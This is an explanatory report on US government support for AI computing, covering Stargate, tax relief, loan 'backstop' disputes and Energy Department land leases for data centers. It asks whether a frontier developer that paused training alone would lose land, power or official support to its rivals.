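# Government support for AI computing, energy and data centers, and what would happen to it if a developer stopped training

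## What support do governments give AI computing, and why might it matter to a developer that pauses?

Governments help companies build, power and use data centers for artificial intelligence. In the United States, this support has grown quickly since January 2025 and ranges from a president's praise at a White House event to the use of federal land. The companies that stand to benefit include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train frontier models, the most capable of their time. Some researchers want such a developer to stop training, alone if necessary, once it can no longer make its next model safe. If governments favor whoever is ahead, a developer that stopped might lose their support to its rivals.

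### Training, inference and power

Developers create an AI model through training, in which computers find patterns in a huge body of data by repeating simple arithmetic. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent frontier training run takes about 100 septillion calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that would take about 400 million years. AI developers finish in months by running hundreds of thousands of specialized chips at once. Running the finished model for a user is called inference. A chatbot's answer takes roughly 100 trillion calculations, so one training run involves about as much arithmetic as a trillion answers. The computing capacity used for training and inference is usually called "compute."

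A training halt is a developer's decision to stop training more capable models. The developer may go on selling the models it has, and for that it still needs compute. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that the power used for AI went in roughly equal parts to training, experiments and inference. If one developer's use followed the same pattern, a halt would free at most two-thirds of its capacity, and less if it kept some back for safety research. (The split may well have moved since.)

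The power used to train AI models has grown about 2.2-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Training compute has grown faster, four- to fivefold a year, but the leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and developers have lengthened training runs by 26% to 50% a year, which spreads the work over more days. Dividing 4.5 by 1.4 for efficiency and by about 1.4 again for duration gives 2.3, close to the growth Epoch AI measured. The largest runs passed 100 megawatts in 2025. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) equates a data center of 100 to 1,000 megawatts with 80,000 to 800,000 homes. S&P Global reported a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI that the largest runs would need 1 to 2 gigawatts (1,000 to 2,000 megawatts) by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much.

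It is simpler to deliver much of this power to one place. Chips in a training run exchange data quickly, so builders pack them close together, and links between distant sites add points of failure. Training doesn't strictly require a single site, since Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, and inference is easy to spread across sites.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest AI data center operating in November 2026 was Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, not counting cooling and other losses, which would add perhaps a fifth at peak. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger sites are coming, including Microsoft's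 Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Sites like these are slow and expensive to build. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, took about two years and $32 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. According to the same guide, power is the main factor in where companies build. It matters more than closeness to users because a model takes far longer to write an answer than the network takes to deliver it. Power also helps explain why so much of this construction is in the United States. The top of Epoch AI's range for US AI data centers in late 2027 is 30 gigawatts, which is around 5% of American generation but would be about half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

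A company can buy chips with money alone, but to get a gigawatt of electricity it also needs a utility willing to connect it, or permission to build its own power plant, and a large site where neighbors and regulators will tolerate the project. Ostrovsky reports that difficulty getting grid connections has held AI companies back, and that many have turned to on-site gas turbines. Government help is valuable because public authorities have a say in nearly all of these requirements.

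### The parties behind a data center

The company that trains a model often owns neither the building nor the chips. A private seller or a federal agency may provide the land. A site developer, such as SB Energy or Brookfield, builds the data center and leases it out. A utility or power plant owner supplies electricity, a chip supplier (usually NVIDIA) supplies the computing equipment, and lenders provide much of the money because they expect the site to earn rent. The AI developer is the tenant, and its payments support the whole arrangement. Some companies fill several of these roles, and the largest cloud companies have the credit to secure their own sites.

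SB Energy is working with NVIDIA on PORTS-Pike, a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease and that will use NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says that frontier developers are growing faster than they can build credit records, and that many cannot yet secure what the industry calls land, power and shell, meaning the site, its electricity supply and the building without the chips. So NVIDIA has guaranteed defined portions of OpenAI's lease and power payments over a 20-year term. It has also made a residual-value commitment, which in leasing is a promise to make up the shortfall if nobody will rent or buy the property for an agreed minimum. Whoever finances the campus can then rely on NVIDIA's credit as well as OpenAI's.

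A data center's owner and user can even be competitors. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis and trained its Grok 4 model there. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user.

Governments offer these companies several kinds of help:

- endorsement, as when a president announces a private project at the White House;
- land, where a federal agency makes a site it owns available for building;
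- permits, through faster reviews for large projects (those eligible under an executive order of July 2025 are Qualifying Projects);
- electricity, meaning help with new power plants or with interconnection, the process and equipment by which a large user joins the grid;
- money and tax relief, from loans to deductions that lower the cost of equipment;
- partnerships with the Energy Department's national laboratories, including the Genesis Mission, a federal program to apply AI to science.

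Most of this support goes to the companies that build and power data centers rather than to the AI developers that rent them. A site developer signs for the land, a power plant's builder needs the permit, and a utility carries out the grid connection. The AI developer benefits because its data center opens sooner or costs less to rent, but it may not be named in any of the paperwork. Even government endorsements tend to go to projects that involve several companies. When President Trump announced Stargate in January 2025, its lead investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, and only OpenAI was a frontier developer. Scientific American's *Here’s What’s in ‘Stargate,’ the $500-Billion Trump-Endorsed Plan to Power U.S. AI* reports that Trump promised to use emergency declarations to make it easier for the venture to get electricity.

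If an AI developer paused training at a data center it rents, an official who wanted to withdraw support from it would often have to act through someone else's lease or permit, which is awkward. But the site developer would still have a permitted, powered building and could look for another tenant, and the most likely candidates include the AI developer's rivals.

### Why stopping alone might backfire

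Concern about pausing alone predates the recent wave of federal support and usually centers on competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in July 2026 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that no single company could slow down by itself without putting itself at a disadvantage. Anthropic (2026) had included a similar view that February in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least protected developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds a second reason for the policy change. Under the old policy, reaching a new capability threshold could trigger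 a costly pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Anthropic has also conceded, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it thinks is missing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also thinks a company has more power to pull others toward good practice when it leads. He favors "pacing", in which developers keep training but take enough time to make each model safe. The earlier essay in the series, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead.

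A developer that pauses training could lose government support as well as ground to its competitors. The strongest version of the argument is that few places can supply a gigawatt of power, and officials can shorten the years it takes to prepare one, which they do because they want their country ahead. At the Stargate announcement, Trump said the aim was to keep AI infrastructure in America, and that "China is a competitor". A developer that stops training no longer serves that purpose, so officials would have little reason to keep helping it and good reason to help the companies still training. The land, power and political goodwill would then go to its rivals, who could train sooner and with more chips than they otherwise would have, and the field as a whole might move faster than before the pause.

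This argument needs two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that a developer gets support because it is at the frontier and would lose that support if it fell behind. The second is that support or capacity one developer loses or gives up can pass to another. Presidential praise, for example, might depend entirely on being ahead, but a developer that lost it would not free up anything for a rival to use. A lease might contain no condition about the quality of anyone's models, and the site could still go to a competitor because the tenant had stopped paying or no longer had a use for the space. NVIDIA expects something like this to be possible in Ohio, where it says it could resell the campus's capacity to another qualified tenant, possibly another AI developer, if OpenAI does not use it. Such a resale would not require a decision by any official.

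It also matters whether other developers pause. If every frontier developer stopped together, none would be left to take over a site for training. The dispute among people who take the dangers of AI seriously is about whether a company should stop alone. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues against the idea that a safety-minded company must stop whether or not it expects the race to continue without it. Alexander would rather such companies stay as far ahead as they can, then use that lead for safety research at the last possible moment. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies that there is a better version of stopping alone, in which the company stops its frontier training runs, moves staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause.

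Irving's plan relies on the developer being able to resume training. A company that had only lost government goodwill for a few months could probably restart easily. If it had given up a gigawatt site and a rival had signed a long lease on it, the company might have to wait years for a replacement. So the harm from a temporary halt depends a good deal on which kinds of support the company can regain.

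### Three questions for every program

The terms of each program might settle these two claims, but general impressions of whom the government likes will not. Three questions help identify the terms that matter.

1. Who is eligible? A rule that turns on megawatts or dollars invested is open to a company with mediocre models and deep pockets. A rule that turned on having the best model would be direct support for the claim about frontier leadership.
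2. Who in fact receives the help? A program can be open to everyone on paper and still go to a handful of companies. The recipient may also be a site developer, which keeps the benefit whatever its tenant does.
3. What event ends the support? It could be a missed construction deadline, unpaid rent, the end of a term, or simply an official's change of mind. Without any condition about training, a halt could still end support by a longer route: customers drift away to newer models, revenue falls, and the developer can no longer pay for the site.

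For support to be redirected, one recipient's loss must also free something for another. Support is rationed when it is limited, so that one recipient's share is unavailable to others. Land is the obvious example. The PORTS-Pike campus has room for about 8 gigawatts, and the first phase of OpenAI's project accounts for 4.25 of them. No competitor can use that part of the campus while OpenAI holds it. If OpenAI left, a competitor could take over a site with its power already arranged.

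One form of support is a tax rule that lets any company deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year it buys it. A developer that stops training and buys fewer chips will claim a smaller deduction, but its rivals' deductions won't change. Rivals may find chips easier to get, but that would be because the developer is buying fewer of them, and it would happen under any tax code.

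## How much public money is behind Stargate?

The federal government committed no money to Stargate when President Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025. He appeared with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank; and Larry Ellison, the chairman of the software and cloud company Oracle. Their companies planned to invest $100 billion in data centers for OpenAI immediately and $500 billion over four years, using their own money and their investors'.

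OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) gives SoftBank "financial responsibility" for the venture. Nolan (2025), in *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*, describes the first $100 billion as private capital. That is nearly right, but one of the four lead investors, MGX, is an Abu Dhabi firm whose founding backers include Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign wealth fund. Stargate may therefore include some public money, though not from the United States.

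Trump's contribution was the promise of emergency declarations. All three executives said he had helped make Stargate possible, but Boak and Miller (2025), in *Trump holds first news conference, announcing major AI investment*, pointed out that the plans went back to the Biden administration and that construction had already started. Ellison said at the event that builders were at work on ten data centers. OpenAI had also been lobbying before Trump took office, telling Biden's Commerce Department in the fall of 2024 that planning and permitting for such projects could be long and complex. A week before he left office, Biden signed an order to lease federal sites for gigawatt-scale data centers, according to Just Security.

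### Stargate in late 2026

It has become harder to say what counts as Stargate. Six months after the announcement, the new company had not made a deal for a single data center, according to PYMNTS's *Stargate Dials Back Near-Term Goal Amid Disagreement Over Data Center Sites*. Construction went ahead anyway, mostly through separate agreements between OpenAI and its partners. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced five more sites and put total planned capacity at nearly 7 gigawatts. The following April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) called Stargate a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans.

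That month, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. OpenAI was counting signed contracts, most of them for capacity not yet built. Two of the 10 gigawatts came from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Amazon was not a partner in the January 2025 announcement.

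Roughly an eighth of the capacity planned at seven American Stargate campuses is in use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) tracked those campuses that April and put their combined planned capacity at more than 9 gigawatts, including cooling and other losses. Only the campus in Abilene, Texas, was operating. Oracle, which owns the chips there, said on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of computing power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by November 1, which would bring the campus to 824 megawatts, or about 1.2 gigawatts with cooling. OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model at Abilene.

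Among the other campuses, the Milam County site had nothing running in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still listed the New Mexico campus as under construction in September. In Shackelford County, Texas, construction was well underway when the state gave the power company VoltaGrid a permit for a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant to supply the campus, Thomas (2026) reported on November 20 in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.

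| Campus | Planned capacity, with cooling (GW) | Hardware owner | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Oracle | Running (November 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Oracle | Under construction (November 2026) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Oracle | Under construction (September 2026) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SoftBank | Under construction (July 2026) |
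| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Oracle | Foundation work (April 2026) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Oracle | Foundation work (April 2026) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | SoftBank | Some land cleared (April 2026) |

OpenAI has added sites since then, including the leased campus in southern Ohio and a 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) puts the cost of the Georgia campus at $30 billion. At Abilene's prices, 3.2 gigawatts of data center with chips would cost far more, so the figure probably excludes most of the chips.

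It has also dropped or delayed some projects, pausing one in Britain because of energy costs and abandoning a site in Norway. It planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* cited a Reuters report that Meta might lease the space. In the end, Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and competitor, teamed up with the site developer, Crusoe, on a 900-megawatt site next door.

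No one has published the partners' total spending. Epoch AI's latest estimate for Abilene is $31.2 billion, a little under a third of the $100 billion that the companies said they would begin deploying immediately. Spending at the unfinished campuses adds to that and could be large.

Future bills will be much larger. In a July 2026 presentation, OpenAI projected spending about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In February it had told investors to expect about $600 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same things. OpenAI expects revenue of roughly $36 billion this year. It can plan on this scale because its partners finance much of the construction, so their borrowing costs matter a great deal to OpenAI.

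### The tax credit and the "backstop"

OpenAI asked the government several times in 2025 to help with that borrowing. In May it proposed to the Energy Department that the government sign offtake agreements, which here are promises to buy a project's computing capacity in advance (OpenAI, 2025). It also suggested "tax credits, loans and other vehicles" for credit enhancement, meaning support that makes a borrower look safer to lenders.

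OpenAI followed with a more specific request on October 27, in a letter to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It asked the administration to work with Congress to widen the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit. The credit, created by the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, returns 35% of what a company invests in a chip factory or in a plant that makes chipmaking equipment (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reported that OpenAI wanted it to cover AI data centers, AI server makers, and grid parts such as transformers. OpenAI argued that this would "lower the effective cost of capital" and draw in private money (quoted in PYMNTS).

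A 35% credit would have been worth almost $11 billion if the whole cost of Abilene had qualified. There is no sign that Congress has acted on the request.

Few people outside the industry had noticed the letter by November 5, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a business conference that the government could help attract investment by guaranteeing loans for the build-out. She used the word "backstop," which in finance means a promise to cover losses if the borrower can't. After fierce criticism, she withdrew the word within hours, writing that it had "muddied the point," according to ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*. Friar said she had meant that the private sector and the government both had to help build industrial capacity.

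David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote on X that the United States had at least five major frontier model companies and that if one failed, "others will take its place." He said in the same post that the administration wanted to make permitting and power generation easier without raising household electricity rates, WMBD Radio reported.

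Sacks was talking about a company that fails in the market, and nothing he wrote amounts to a policy on a developer that chooses to pause while it still has customers and cash. But his remark suggests that he saw frontier developers as replaceable and cared more about keeping an American industry than about any one company in it. An official who thinks this way has little reason to rescue or punish a developer that stops training, as long as the others continue.

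Altman replied the same day in a post that Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) quoted: "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers." He added that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. According to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*, he did favor governments building their own AI infrastructure.

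This is hard to reconcile fully with what OpenAI had asked for in May, because a loan that serves as credit enhancement does much the same job as a guarantee, even if it isn't strictly one. In a November 18 letter to Sacks and Kratsios, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that OpenAI had also asked the administration to provide grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents support industries vital to national defense. Warren suspected that the company was tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that officials would have to save it, and she asked whether anyone in the administration had drawn up plans for an "explicit or implicit backstop."

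Others doubted that Sacks's refusal would last. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, argued that if officials really believe the race with China is existential, their reasoning leads naturally to public money. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *A tale of two AI capitalisms*, thought Sacks was already preparing the way for a bailout in a post he wrote 18 days after the first one. Neither man could point to a government payment. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reported that OpenAI did get a guarantee for its Ohio lease in August 2026, but from a private company, Nvidia, which also put $1.5 billion into the site developer.

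### Tax relief that already exists

Data center companies benefit from tax rules that were already law or before Congress when this dispute began. The main federal one, accelerated depreciation, lets a company deduct the cost of new equipment in the first year instead of over several years. Congress made it permanent in July 2025.

Deducting the full price of AI chips at once helps a company less than it sounds, because the total deduction is the same and only comes sooner. On $10 billion of chips, at the 21% federal corporate tax rate, the deduction saves $2.1 billion in tax whether the company takes it at once or over the usual five-year schedule. With a discount rate of 8% a year, taking it at once is worth about $260 million more in today's money. A 35% tax credit on the same chips would be worth $3.5 billion.

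The deduction also doesn't necessarily go to the AI developer. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, so Oracle claims it. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to figures in Warren's letter, so it would have had little taxable profit to offset. OpenAI gains only if Oracle passes on some of the saving through lower prices.

State governments also give up revenue, chiefly by exempting data center equipment from sales tax. Chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, and an operator can claim the exemption each time it replaces them. Virginia's exemption, which has been among the most expensive, saved companies about $928 million in fiscal year 2023, according to the state legislature's audit commission. To qualify there, a company generally has to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs, regardless of how good its tenant's models are.

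Bloomberg's opinion article *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* counts these exemptions, higher utility bills and strain on local grids as part of the public cost of AI. OpenAI has tried to address the complaint about bills by pledging in November 2026 to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future American campuses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). The pledge covers only campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, and other companies are building most of the Stargate sites.

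### The Commerce Department's financing initiative

The administration has come closest to offering data centers direct finance in a single paragraph in section 3 of *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, the executive order of July 23, 2025. In it, Trump told the Commerce Department to launch an initiative to financially support Qualifying Projects. The support "could include" loans and loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which is close to the list OpenAI had sent the Energy Department two months earlier. Trump also told other agencies to report any existing funds that might help.

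Trump set no amount or deadline for the initiative. An executive order cannot create funding, and section 10 makes this one subject to the availability of appropriations. Commerce would therefore need either money that Congress had already approved for a suitable purpose or a new law. Under the same section, the order gives nobody a right they could enforce in court.

More than 16 months later, there is no public record of Commerce paying out any money under section 3. Commerce has not announced a program, published a list of applicants or named a recipient.

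The department has made other deals that are easy to confuse with this one. In October 2025 it announced an $80 billion agreement with Westinghouse to build nuclear reactors, which might eventually power data centers, but the following June Latitude Media's *DOE is dedicating $17.5 billion in loans to the nuclear supply chain* reported that it was still unclear how and when the money would be provided. In July 2026 Commerce said it would take equity in seven technology companies in return for federal funding, according to Nitzberg (2026), in *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies*. Nothing connects that plan to the data center order. The federal loans that have gone ahead are for energy and come from the Energy Department. They include $3.26 billion for the Texas grid, according to Patteson (2026), in *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*.

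### What the endorsement was worth

Even without federal money, the president's endorsement could have helped Stargate. Oracle's shares rose 7% on the day of the announcement. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, thought the project might calm investors who were nervous about the pace of the AI boom. Projects like this rely on debt, and a lender may charge less if it believes that the government wants the project finished and will remove obstacles. Lowering the interest rate on $100 billion of loans by half a percentage point would save $500 million a year.

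The share price is weak evidence for this. Investors learned on the same day that Oracle had a leading role in a $500 billion building program, and that news would have moved the price even without the president's presence. Nobody has shown that Stargate's partners borrowed more cheaply because of the White House event. If lenders had taken the event as a sign that the federal government would back OpenAI, Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio would have been less necessary.

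The case that OpenAI benefits from access to officials is stronger. OpenAI has thanked the administration for its help in redeveloping the federal land in Ohio, and a company whose chief executive has stood beside the president can presumably reach officials when it needs to. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that help came from the relationship, because the administration has wanted data centers on federal land regardless of the tenant.

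The argument that the event was mostly publicity is based on timing. Satellite images and filings indicate that land clearing at Abilene began in the spring of 2024, and the news site The Information reported on the project that March. In December 2024, Son promised to invest $100 billion in the United States over four years, and it isn't clear how much of Stargate's first $100 billion was in addition to that. Companies outside Stargate have since built as fast. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene was the third-largest AI data center in operation in November 2026, behind Amazon and Anthropic's campus in Indiana and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

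The president's approval has also done little to sway the state and local authorities whose consent the sites need. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, and the Michigan campus has met local opposition. Texas, which has three of Stargate's seven original campuses, stopped approving permits for data center gas plants for two months in the fall of 2026. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on pausing all data center permits until the state adopts new safeguards.

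## Who gets federal land for data centers, and on what terms?

A company that builds on federal land can avoid some of these local fights. For example, the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) offered a site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that is inside the city but not subject to its zoning rules. As landlord, the government chooses the company and writes the lease.

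The Energy Department's land program is the furthest along. The department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025, three months after President Biden's order on leasing federal land, and chose four that July. By late 2026 it had picked companies for Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina, turned down the proposals for Oak Ridge, and apparently announced nothing for Idaho. The selected companies finance infrastructure, build it or supply its power, and none trains frontier models.

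### From a list of sites to a building

With its April 2025 list, the Department of Energy issued a request for information asking companies what they would need to build at the 16 sites. It then narrowed the list to Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant and the Savannah River Site, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). All four are nuclear complexes dating from the Manhattan Project or the early Cold War. In the department's July announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said they could host power generation as well as data centers.

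Each site's office next published a request for offers and gave bidders two to three months to answer. The department then selects a company, which gains only the right to negotiate. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, is handling the Savannah River project. When it chose the engineering contractor Amentum in July 2026, it said the selection was not a final lease award (NNSA, 2026).

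At Oak Ridge, the department and the company were supposed to agree on a nonbinding term sheet and then a lease, all within 90 days of the deadline for proposals. Talks would end automatically after that unless the department extended them. The department also has to review the project's environmental effects. It can sign a lease before finishing the review if the lease depends on the outcome, but the company normally can't break ground until the review is over.

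The Department of Energy expected a data center at Oak Ridge to need 6 to 18 months for design, permits and financing, then one to two years for construction, and to operate for at least ten years after that. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the same periods for Idaho.

Officials hoped to select partners by the end of 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, but they did not announce the first selections at the four sites until July 2026. A fifth site, at Portsmouth, Ohio, moved ahead of all four.

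Even if Paducah now keeps to its schedule, the builders will finish in 2031, six years after the site appeared on the list. OpenAI's Abilene campus, on private land, took about two years. The comparison is rough because Paducah is a larger project with its own power plant, but so far building on federal land has not been faster.

### The four sites in late 2026

| Site | Land on offer | Offers due | Company chosen | Latest known state |
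|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | About 785 acres | January 30, 2026 | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | Lease not yet signed (August 2026) |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 3,103 acres | December 5, 2025 | Amentum | Lease talks (July 2026) |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | About 245 acres | December 1, 2025 | None | Proposals turned down for now (August 2026) |
| Idaho National Laboratory | About 44,000 acres | November 7, 2025 | None announced | Unclear |

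Paducah is the largest of these projects. The investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, and the power company NextEra Energy will build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage. The investment totals more than $100 billion, all of it private, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power contract.

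The $100 billion almost certainly includes chips. At Abilene's prices, a campus of this size would cost $47 billion to $68 billion with chips, depending on whether the 1.8 gigawatts includes cooling. The power plant and batteries would add to that. The department has not said which company will buy the chips or which will use them.

Besides collecting rent, the government wants the deal to bring new industry to Paducah while the site is cleaned up. The plant there enriched uranium until 2013, and ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reported that the department expects the cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion. Officials describe Paducah as part of a program to turn former nuclear sites into "American Energy Hubs," and they had reasons to want a large private employer there before AI leadership became a concern.

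At Savannah River, Amentum has proposed a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, first from natural gas and later from nuclear reactors. Its consortium includes DC BLOX, a company that builds digital infrastructure. NNSA has not announced a cost, an opening date or an AI tenant.

The department received proposals for Oak Ridge. In August 2026 a spokesman, Ben Williams, said it was turning them down for now and concentrating on completing the Portsmouth and Paducah leases, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. Williams gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later. Part of the land was also awkward to build on, because officials presumed that any new building on the footprint of K-25, a mile-long uranium plant that is now in a national historical park, would have to convey the plant's scale.

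Idaho has by far the most land. The request covered up to 100,000 acres, according to *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, and the department had identified about 44,000 of them for AI projects. It expected to announce its selection on December 19, 2025. Almost a year later, it does not appear to have announced one and has not publicly said that it canceled the competition.

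The department has plenty of land. If Brookfield's campus fills all 785 acres that the law firm Perkins Coie reported were available at Paducah, the 44,000 acres in Idaho would hold about 100 gigawatts at the same density, more than three times the top of Epoch AI's range for all US AI data centers in late 2027. Sites with power are scarcer, and at Oak Ridge the limit seems to have been how many leases officials were willing to work on at once. A company that won one of those leases was taking an opportunity its competitors could not easily get, even though there was empty federal land next door.

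### What the department asked bidders for

The Oak Ridge request is the best public guide to what the department wants from a bidder, although it won't lead to a lease for now. Officials planned to judge proposals on five factors. The two most important, which together outweighed the other three, were the return to the government (mainly rent) and the bidder's ability to finance the project. The bidder's organization and past performance came next, and the description of the project and the plan for carrying it out counted least.

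The department required bidders to propose their own rent for development, construction and operation, and to support it with evidence about the local property market. They could also offer payment in kind, such as shared infrastructure, where the law allowed it. McDonald and colleagues wrote that the department wanted mostly cash in Idaho.

The land itself may carry little subsidy if the company pays market rent. Under the Oak Ridge terms, the company would also have taken the land as is, paid for its own utility connections and posted a bond for eventual demolition. A bidder that wanted federal loans had another reason not to seek a discount. The department's loan office can cover up to 80% of an energy project's eligible cost for as long as 30 years, but it generally cannot back a project that receives other federal support. It makes an exception for projects on federal land that pay full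 market rent in cash.

A company gets a large site with a single owner that wants it developed. Paducah also has transmission capacity, water and fiber-optic lines in place, which are worth more to a data center than cheap land.

Data center projects did not have to meet a minimum size in megawatts to bid for land at Oak Ridge. By contrast, the July 2025 executive order on permitting requires a data center project to have more than 100 megawatts of new demand for AI, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). Bidders at Oak Ridge had to be American companies with majority domestic ownership and control.

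None of the five factors concerned the quality of anyone's AI models. The closest was efficiency, for which bidders had to explain how they would get the most AI work out of a given amount of power and cooling, a test of the building and the chips. Officials also did not distinguish between training and inference, writing of computing capacity for "AI training and/or inference workloads." A proposal naming a user that had stopped training and only served its existing models would have met the same criteria.

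A frontier developer might have had a small advantage at the Oak Ridge site next to the national laboratory. Officials there wanted the project to support the laboratory's research and bring technology companies together around supercomputing, AI and quantum computing. A strong AI partner would have helped with that, but a maker of quantum computers might have too.

The criteria elsewhere seem to have been similar. Nuclear News reported that the department would evaluate proposals for Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Idaho on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for getting permits. In Idaho, the department would also favor proposals that included new nuclear power.

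Criteria like these do not prevent favoritism. The department reserved the right to reject every Oak Ridge proposal and to consider other factors, including geography and the use of American suppliers. Politicians can also lobby for a project. When the department announced the Paducah deal, Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said he had "personally advocated with the Secretary" for it. Officials could probably have favored a bidder with a famous AI tenant without breaking their published rules. There is no public evidence that they did, and they announced no AI tenant at either of the sites where they made a choice.

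### How a lease could end or change hands

The department reserved the right to end a lease "under certain conditions", most of which the two sides would define later in the lease itself. It specified in advance that it could terminate over a security or foreign-influence risk that the company had not been able to fix. A lease signed before the environmental review would also end if the department then decided against the project. The Oak Ridge terms did not make a lease depend on a user's progress in AI, but the final leases for Paducah and Savannah River could contain conditions that the Oak Ridge request did not.

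When a lease ended, the company would have to clear the site and restore the land, unless the government chose to keep the buildings, which it could do without paying for them. If a project failed after construction, the department might therefore end up with an empty data center it could offer to someone else.

The rules on transfers matter more in ordinary circumstances. The company could not sublet the site or transfer the lease to another company without the department's written approval, which the department could withhold "for any justifiable reason." It would also need permission to use the lease as collateral for a loan. An AI developer that rented a building from the leaseholder would presumably be a subtenant and need approval. A developer that bought computing capacity as a service might not need it, because the department treated such customers separately, under the heading of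 subscription and offtake agreements.

Bidders had to describe their planned customers, state how long those customers had committed for, and explain what they would do if one left. The department was therefore planning for the loss of a customer before it had chosen a leaseholder, and it expected the leaseholder to deal with that loss.
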